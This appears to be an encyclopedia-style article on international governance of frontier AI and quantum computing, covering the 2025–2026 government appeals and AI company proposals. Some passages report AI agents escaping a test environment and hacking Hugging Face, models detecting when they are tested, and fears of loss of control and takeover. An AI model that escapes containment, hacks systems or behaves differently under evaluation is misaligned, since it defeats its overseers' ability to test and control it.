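# Global governance of frontier technologies by governments and companies

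## Frontier technologies and the kinds of rules that can govern them

Global governance of frontier technologies is the attempt by governments, companies and international organisations to agree on rules for new technologies whose effects cross borders. The rules range from treaties between states to safety policies that a company writes for itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing are the technologies most often at issue. In November 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Designing such a framework requires knowing how companies build these technologies and which kinds of rules can apply to them.

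### What counts as a frontier technology

The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Leveraging frontier technologies and innovation to advance regional integration* (2025) notes that frontier technologies have no official definition and lists their typical attributes instead: radical novelty, fast growth, distinctness from the technology they grew out of, a large effect on several fields, and uncertainty about where they will lead. Their breadth and uncertainty make them hard to regulate. A technology that affects many industries falls between regulators who each oversee one, and lawmakers cannot write precise rules in advance for effects they cannot foresee. For governance, a frontier technology is therefore a new, fast-developing technology with wide effects that existing rules do not yet fit.

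The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has a longer list of 17 technologies, including AI, robotics, solar panels, electric vehicles and gene editing. It omits quantum computing, perhaps because UNCTAD measures technologies by market size and asks how poorer countries can share in them.

Most technologies on that list give little reason for international safety rules. A badly built solar farm is chiefly a problem for the country that built it. But an AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker break into computers anywhere, and a large quantum computer could break the few encryption methods that much of the world's digital traffic relies on. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this cross-border argument about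 AI when he joined an international appeal in September 2026. The argument had grown stronger in July, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

Other technologies also pose dangers across borders. *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world* (Schive and Banin, 2025) groups synthetic biology and autonomous weapons with AI and quantum computing. But biological weapons have had a treaty since the 1970s, while AI and quantum computing had no such treaty when they emerged. AI is also more prominent in the debate than quantum computing. The appeals political leaders made in the autumn of 2026 were about AI, while quantum computing comes up mainly in connection with encryption.

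### How companies make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. It consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. Training produces the weights, so programmers don't enter them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training in order.

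Developers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through an AI model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights each time it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and test it until it meets their specification. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as filters for harmful content and tools for web access, and release it.

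How a company releases a model affects what later rules can do. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, where it can monitor use and cut off abuse. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall such an "open-weight" model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Companies use some systems only internally, and outsiders know least about those.

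Only a few companies can do this at the frontier, because computing power, or "compute", is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because companies also need chips to run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and SpaceXAI, in fifth place, about 600,000. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

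Belfield (2024) concludes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules for frontier AI can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. Belfield defines frontier AI as models that are trained with more computing operations than any before them, at the time about 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros), and that may threaten national security. A compute threshold is attractive because a company knows before training roughly how much compute it will use, whereas dangerous abilities are often discovered only afterwards.

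The threshold has become less useful, however, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer on each question. The size of the original training run therefore predicts less about what the model can do. The big companies' lead is also short, partly because a smaller developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a cheap technique called distillation. Epoch AI found that in cyber skills the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months. Rules that cover only the leading companies may therefore provide only months before other developers catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a rule about chips would apply first to those firms.

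### What a quantum computer is

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits, which engineers make from single atoms, particles of light or tiny circuits cooled to near absolute zero. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition. Qubits can also be linked so that measuring one gives immediate information about another. Krelina (2025) explains in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* that the number of combinations qubits can represent together doubles with each one added, so *n* qubits can represent 2ⁿ combinations, and ten can represent 1,024. An ordinary computer would need more than 16 petabytes (16 million gigabytes) of memory to store the full state of 50 qubits.

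Measuring a quantum computer's qubits yields only one of their possible combinations of values, so the computer cannot try every answer at once and pick the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers tend to cancel out, so that the right one turns up often enough over repeated runs. Mathematicians know how to do this with a clear advantage over ordinary computers for only a few kinds of problem, so quantum computers will work alongside ordinary ones and take over particular subtasks.

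One of those tasks is simulating molecules, and *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) names chemistry, drug discovery and energy as fields that could benefit. Another is breaking codes. Banking, secure messaging and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, that could take an ordinary computer billions of years. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them in minutes with an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

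No existing quantum computer is large or reliable enough to break widely used encryption. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* describes how heat or vibration can disturb a qubit in the middle of a calculation. Engineers therefore spread the information of one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In July 2025, Krelina wrote that quantum computers had no tangible advantage in any practical application. The hardware has since improved, and Rojas (2026) reported in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that a machine with 70 logical qubits had completed a task that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Babbush and Neven of Google estimate that just under 1,200 logical qubits would be enough to break one widely used form of encryption. Replacements that resist quantum attack, known as post-quantum cryptography, already exist and run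 on ordinary computers.

### Five kinds of rule

Calls for a "framework" often leave open what kind of rule the speaker has in mind. The differences are large.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that join | Protest, loss of the treaty's benefits, sanctions, or a case before a court whose authority the state has accepted |
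| Soft law (declarations, codes, commitments) | Governments and international organisations, sometimes with companies | Nobody in law | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies and their expert committees | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a buyer demands it | The product fails the test and may lose its certificate or its customers |
| National law | Legislatures and regulators | People and companies within the country's legal reach | Fines, orders to stop, bans, prosecution |
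| Self-regulation | A company or an industry | Those who adopt it | Whatever they have provided for, which may be nothing |

Soft law is the quickest kind of rule for governments to agree on, but it has limits. The September 2026 appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by more than 20 leaders, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. But it creates no agency or testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds that trigger action. A declaration on the military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by mid-2025, is also voluntary. Such texts can still matter because negotiators often start from language that governments have already accepted.

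Technical standards get their force from the need for systems to work together. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three algorithms for post-quantum cryptography. A foreign software company has no legal duty to use them, but it has a strong practical reason to do so, because two programs can exchange encrypted messages only if both use the same method. That makes control over standards valuable, and Krelina describes disputes inside international standards bodies over quantum communication as a possible "strategic battleground".

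AI governance has so far relied heavily on self-regulation. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The frameworks vary in quality. Schive and Banin cite research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found strong deployment safeguards at some companies and none at others. A company can also rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to make these practices legal duties. One is the European Union, whose AI Act works like national law across the member states and binds companies directly.

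Rules can move between these categories. A test that one company invents can become common practice in the industry and then a published standard, which a legislature can require by name. This route suits frontier technologies fairly well because the first people able to write a sensible test usually work for the companies.

### Public authority and private capability

The central difficulty is that treaties bind states, while companies hold most of the knowledge and equipment. UNCTAD reports that 100 companies account for more than 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development. About half have their headquarters in the United States, and China is the only developing country with any firms in the group. Belfield noted in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier AI model when the company announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

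In March 2026 Google's researchers announced that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with about a twentieth of the physical qubits previously estimated. They consulted the US government, then withheld the design of the attack and published a mathematical proof that lets others check the claim without seeing the method. A private company thus decided how much to publish of a discovery that bears on the security of every state. Withholding the design may well have been prudent, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Physics World, doubted that it would help for long.

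The gap is wider because all five AI developers in Epoch AI's estimates belong to American companies, and neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal. A treaty among the signatories would apply directly to those developers only where they sell or operate in the signatories' territory. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that China's government has said no single nation or company can deal with the risks of AI alone. This is true, but it doesn't specify who would have authority over whom.

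### From treaty text to company practice

A treaty binds companies only through the laws of states. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, bans chemical weapons and requires each member state to pass laws that apply the ban to people and companies on its territory. States must also declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. The US Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Department of Commerce wrote the detailed regulations. One of the chemicals covered is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that can also be used to make mustard gas. An American plant that produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it in a year must keep inventory records and file an annual declaration with the department. The government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague,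 and plants that handle larger amounts must admit the organisation's inspectors for occasional visits.

Belfield proposes a similar chain for frontier AI. An international agency would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries comply. Each government would write the safeguards into domestic rules, which would require companies to notify the authorities before a frontier training run, assess the risks, and share the results of their safety tests. Limits on access to chips would pressure countries and companies to comply. A country without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate them. These limits look powerful because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than for any of the nuclear-related goods that exporting states control. Belfield acknowledges that the approach depends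 on frontier models continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips, and developers have since become better at spreading training across several sites.

AI regulation faces a further obstacle because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is as confidently as an inspector can weigh a tonne of thiodiglycol. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A legislature can readily order a company to report its chips or its training runs, but before ordering it to build a safe model, the legislature would need a test of safety that a court could apply.

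## What governments have asked for and the reasons they give

Most government appeals since 2025 centre on testing. Their signatories want someone other than the developer to examine the most capable AI models before release, and want countries to tell each other quickly about serious accidents. They disagree about how binding these measures should be and who should carry them out.

Governments agreed to manage AI risks together as early as 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. The United States and China both signed, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on criteria for judging the risks of frontier models, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that their statement lacked specifics.

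### The call for red lines

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, three research and advocacy groups published an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. More than 200 people signed the letter, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

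The organisers left the choice of prohibitions to governments and offered only examples. CoinGeek listed their examples, which were bans on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers were firmer about enforcement. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported that they wanted verification that auditors can check and an independent body to oversee the agreement.

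The examples would need very different kinds of enforcement. Only the few states with nuclear weapons can let AI decide whether to launch them, and the United States had already committed under President Biden not to do so. But any company, or anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model, might release a dangerous cyber agent.

The deadline is about to pass without an agreement. In late November 2026 Guterres was still asking states to start talks on a milder framework, and HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream". The signatories of the Finland–Norway call of September 2026 want a weaker version of the red line, under which states would meet when models cross certain capability thresholds. The states would still have to decide at that meeting whether to prohibit anything.

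### The Finland–Norway call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. Press counts of the signatories vary. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. Eleven of the states are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The number of states had grown to 32 by the eve of the Barbados summit in November, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

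Støre said that he acted because people at AI companies had voiced concern about their own systems, Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. The signatories ask three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks.
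2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

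The wording is firm towards companies and cautious towards states. Yet "mandatory" means little in a request to companies without a law to enforce it, and the signatories do not promise to pass one. They also leave open who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access is enough. The value of a test depends on both. For example, an evaluator who can only question a finished model learns much less than one who can also study it with its safeguards removed.

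Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. He argued that governments are losing control of companies but could regain it now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him as saying that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would quickly end irresponsible conduct. He is right that a treaty takes years, and nothing in the Finland–Norway call prevents the EU from enforcing its own law in the meantime. But his remedy depends on legal power over the companies. Kenya, which signed the call, has no frontier developer on its territory, and the market it could close to one is much smaller than the EU's.

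France, which was not among the first signatories, instead got companies to sign alongside governments. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. President Emmanuel Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed this Paris Call for AI Security. He also proposed requiring companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the EU adopted that condition, a company that rejected these non-binding principles would lose access to hundreds of millions of customers.

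### Guterres's framework and the Bridgetown Call to Action

At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held by the UN and Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked for a framework within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight". Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the framework's proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying them.

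Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained the plan to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Countries would keep their own rules but use the same terms, run comparable tests, and tell each other about serious incidents and near misses. A regulator in Nairobi could then rely on a test result from Singapore without repeating the test. Gill has also said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

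Governments could plausibly agree on that much in a year. Independent oversight is harder to include in such a framework because an overseer needs the right to inspect a company, and only the countries where the developers work could grant that right.

The deadline is also less firm than it sounds. On the same day, Guterres described the Bridgetown call as one for states "to begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the request. The next opportunities to do so are a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027 and a summit in Switzerland in June.

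The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, deals largely with investment. Xinhua reports that the hosts use it to urge governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that the countries of a region share pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, so that each country has a basic level of compute. Guterres wants a global fund for AI capacity to start with pledges of about $3 billion. But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the document contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors, and that it is unclear which states will formally endorse it.

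### Burnham's four guardrails

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes the members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign it at their summit in November 2027, when Britain chairs the group. The G20 is an attractive choice because the United States and China both belong to it, though President Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

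*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

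Burnham took his reasons from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. Because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, the directors think that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remain "highly uncertain". They also see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to the summary of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the signs of self-improvement may become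 visible only after it has begun. If so, a rule that applies only once there is clear evidence would take effect too late.

The institute's measurements support part of this. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. This is rapid growth in one dangerous skill. The directors offer a judgement on the separate question of whether AI will soon improve itself without people.

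The guardrails only partly address the danger Burnham describes. He calls recursive self-improvement a tipping point, but none of the four guardrails specifies when a company would have to stop. The first also describes an outcome that the institute itself says nobody can yet guarantee for much stronger systems. The third would be the easiest to turn into a rule, because a government can readily see whether a company has given the experts access.

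Burnham accepts that November 2027 is too late to begin. The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and the companies. Darren Jones, a former minister, had gone further in September by asking for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

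### Which reasons matter to which states

Interest in AI has spread well beyond the states that build it, and governments do not all want the same thing from a framework. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017.

The most widely shared reason is that harm crosses borders. This matters most to rich, highly digital states, which have the most to lose from cyberattacks. Burnham cited a November cyberattack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and said AI tools had enabled it. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the authorities had not yet identified the attacker, so the case is better evidence that AI strengthens cyberattacks than that this attack came from abroad. In the Norwegian Government's *Expectations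 for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech given in Japan, Norway's representative argued that criminals use AI to defraud people across borders and that Norway could not stop them alone. Fraud does cross borders, but it is a poor reason to test frontier models because criminals can commit it with much weaker ones.

Weak national capacity matters most to poorer states. Gill cites World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams deal with events such as cyberattacks, so the figures are only indirect evidence of who can test an AI model. Language is a more direct reason for local testing. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles.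 A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may need a separate test in each language its users speak. National wealth alone does not explain the gaps in capacity, since the American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

States that use frontier AI but do not build it worry about depending on foreign suppliers. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), states that adopt foreign systems have no say over the values built into the models, and the supplier's government can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, but states that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily. The Finland–Norway text does not give this reason, perhaps because signatories would have had to name the countries they depend on.

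Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has a different fear about foreign suppliers. She wants the power to cut off a model in an emergency and would make that a condition of purchase. She also thinks an AI developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. But Barbados has little bargaining power. A company might accept such terms to keep the European market, as Macron proposes, but it could stop selling to a country of fewer than 300,000 people. Small states would do better to negotiate the terms together, which gives them a strong reason to want an international framework even if they have no frontier developer to regulate.

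Unequal access is the other main concern of developing countries, and it can conflict with the demand for control. Leaders who fear a loss of control want developers to test models longer before releasing them, which can delay access for countries whose leaders fear exclusion and want AI sooner. Gill responds that people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but the hospital would still need money for compute. The Finland–Norway signatories address both concerns by asking for oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits. They offer trusted evaluation to every region but no money or chips. A framework that offered developing countries only tests and reporting duties would leave out much of what their leaders asked for at Bridgetown.

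The table compares the calls by what each would require, of whom and by when.

| Call | What it would require | Of whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI red lines (September 2025) | An agreement on prohibitions, with verification and an independent oversight body | Governments | End of 2026 |
| Finland–Norway call (September 2026) | Testing before release and independent evaluation | Companies | No date |
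| | Common standards, shared incident reports, help with evaluation for every region | Governments and regional organisations | No date |
| | Exploring a new international institution | UN member states | No date |
| Guterres's framework (November 2026) | Shared safety measures, comparable tests, transparency and independent oversight | UN member states, and companies through national rules | November 2027 |
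| Bridgetown Call to Action (November 2026) | More investment in AI capacity in the Global South | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | No date |
| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse | G20 governments, and through them developers | G20 summit, November 2027 |

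## What technology companies have asked for and how to judge their motives

Technology companies have also asked for international rules, and in 2026 some proposed giving governments more power than most governments have claimed. Their leaders know the technology better than almost any official, but they would also be subject to the rules and could profit from them. A government that receives such a proposal therefore has to consider its author's interests as well as its content.

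### Two earlier proposals

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", named after the treaties that protect civilians in war. Governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure or technology companies. They would also report software flaws to the makers instead of saving them for attacks. An independent body, which Smith compared to the IAEA, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Almost all of these duties would have fallen on states, and Microsoft, whose software was a frequent target, would have benefited.

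States never negotiated the treaty Smith had proposed, and soft law took its place. In 2018 Microsoft and more than 30 other companies signed a pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. The same year, France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration open to states and companies.

OpenAI offered to accept duties itself. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes an international authority like the IAEA for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how a company deploys its models, and it might track projects by their compute and energy use. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The founders also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the annual growth of frontier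 capabilities, an idea that came up again in 2026.

They expected companies to adopt parts of this regime voluntarily and individual countries to follow. Both have partly happened, since a dozen companies have published safety frameworks and the EU has turned some of their practices into law. The international authority still does not exist. OpenAI has kept a vaguer form of the idea in *Our principles*, which mentions periods when the company will need to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before going further.

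### The proposals of 2026

Until 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked mainly for transparency laws, because he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write stricter ones. He changed his mind after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous frontier AI could be in cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked in June for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

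Under this plan, a government agency or government-licensed private evaluators would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A coalition of democracies would adopt compatible rules, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join once they met its standards.

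Anthropic published a more detailed legislative proposal alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

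On 17 June the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met AI executives over lunch at their summit in Evian, France. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did executives from Meta and the French company Mistral. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Amodei urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter". *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, interprets the executives' main aim as avoiding different rules in each country. It recommends that governments accept the offer of common standards, provided that civil society and governments help write them and somebody enforces them. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, though its advice is stricter than the companies' offer.

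Altman set out his own plan in the Financial Times that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. That would give the forum leverage that the UN lacks, but would also deepen the dependence on American suppliers that many states already fear.

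By September Amodei wanted the companies to slow down as well. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

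His plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the possible agreements with China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within 48 hours, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

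On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for an American law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a model when they train it and use it internally, as well as when they sell it.
2. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
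3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo Altman and Brockman published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even an AI that shares human values could escape human control if people can no longer understand what it does. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each one.

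OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold for training compute misses those gains too. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code.

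### How much power governments would have

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead the body that sets the standards. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that none of them wants a broad crackdown on AI. They disagree about who should have the final decision. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises, while Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release from the start.

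| Proposal | Who would judge the models | What they could do about a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international authority (2023) | An international agency | Inspect it and restrict its deployment |
| Amodei's agency (June 2026) | A US agency or licensed evaluators | Block or reverse its release |
| Altman's forum (summer 2026) | A US-led international forum | Withhold certification, and with it access to models and markets |
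| Amodei's five principles (November 2026) | Government agencies or authorised third parties | Block its training or release |
| OpenAI's memo (November 2026) | Not specified; the companies would agree on the standards | Not specified |

OpenAI has moved away from its 2023 support for an international inspector. Diario TI points out that the new memo gives governments no particular role and does not specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. An agreement between companies does have the advantage of speed. Amodei also wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislatures work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he considers such standards a supplement to law and argues that only a legal duty can make every company comply.

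The 2026 proposals are also less international than they sound, because the United States would lead the institutions even though their effects would reach many countries. Kenya, for example, could adopt the standards or buy a certified model without a vote on what the certificate required.

### Why a company might want rules that bind its rivals

A company that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, and it complains that it had no way to know whether other companies were doing the same. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is about a fifth of the lead that Epoch AI estimates the best closed models had over the best open-weight one in cyber skills. A common rule would let companies be careful without this disadvantage,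 and here their interest largely coincides with the public's.

Legal liability gives them another reason. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Congressman Ro Khanna demanded civil and criminal liability for developers whose AI breaks the law. A company that faces such claims may welcome a rule that defines adequate care, because it can then show a court that it complied. If compliance were a complete defence, companies could escape liability by passing tests they helped to design. Amodei rejects this, arguing in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

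Rules can also help a careful company prove that it is careful. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after candidates told them this. Customers sometimes have the same effect. But a hospital or a bank cannot easily tell whether a well-written safety policy is sound, and a trustworthy outside test would show them. In 2025, Amodei gave a less flattering reason for rules when he warned that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he thought a law might be necessary to keep companies disclosing them.

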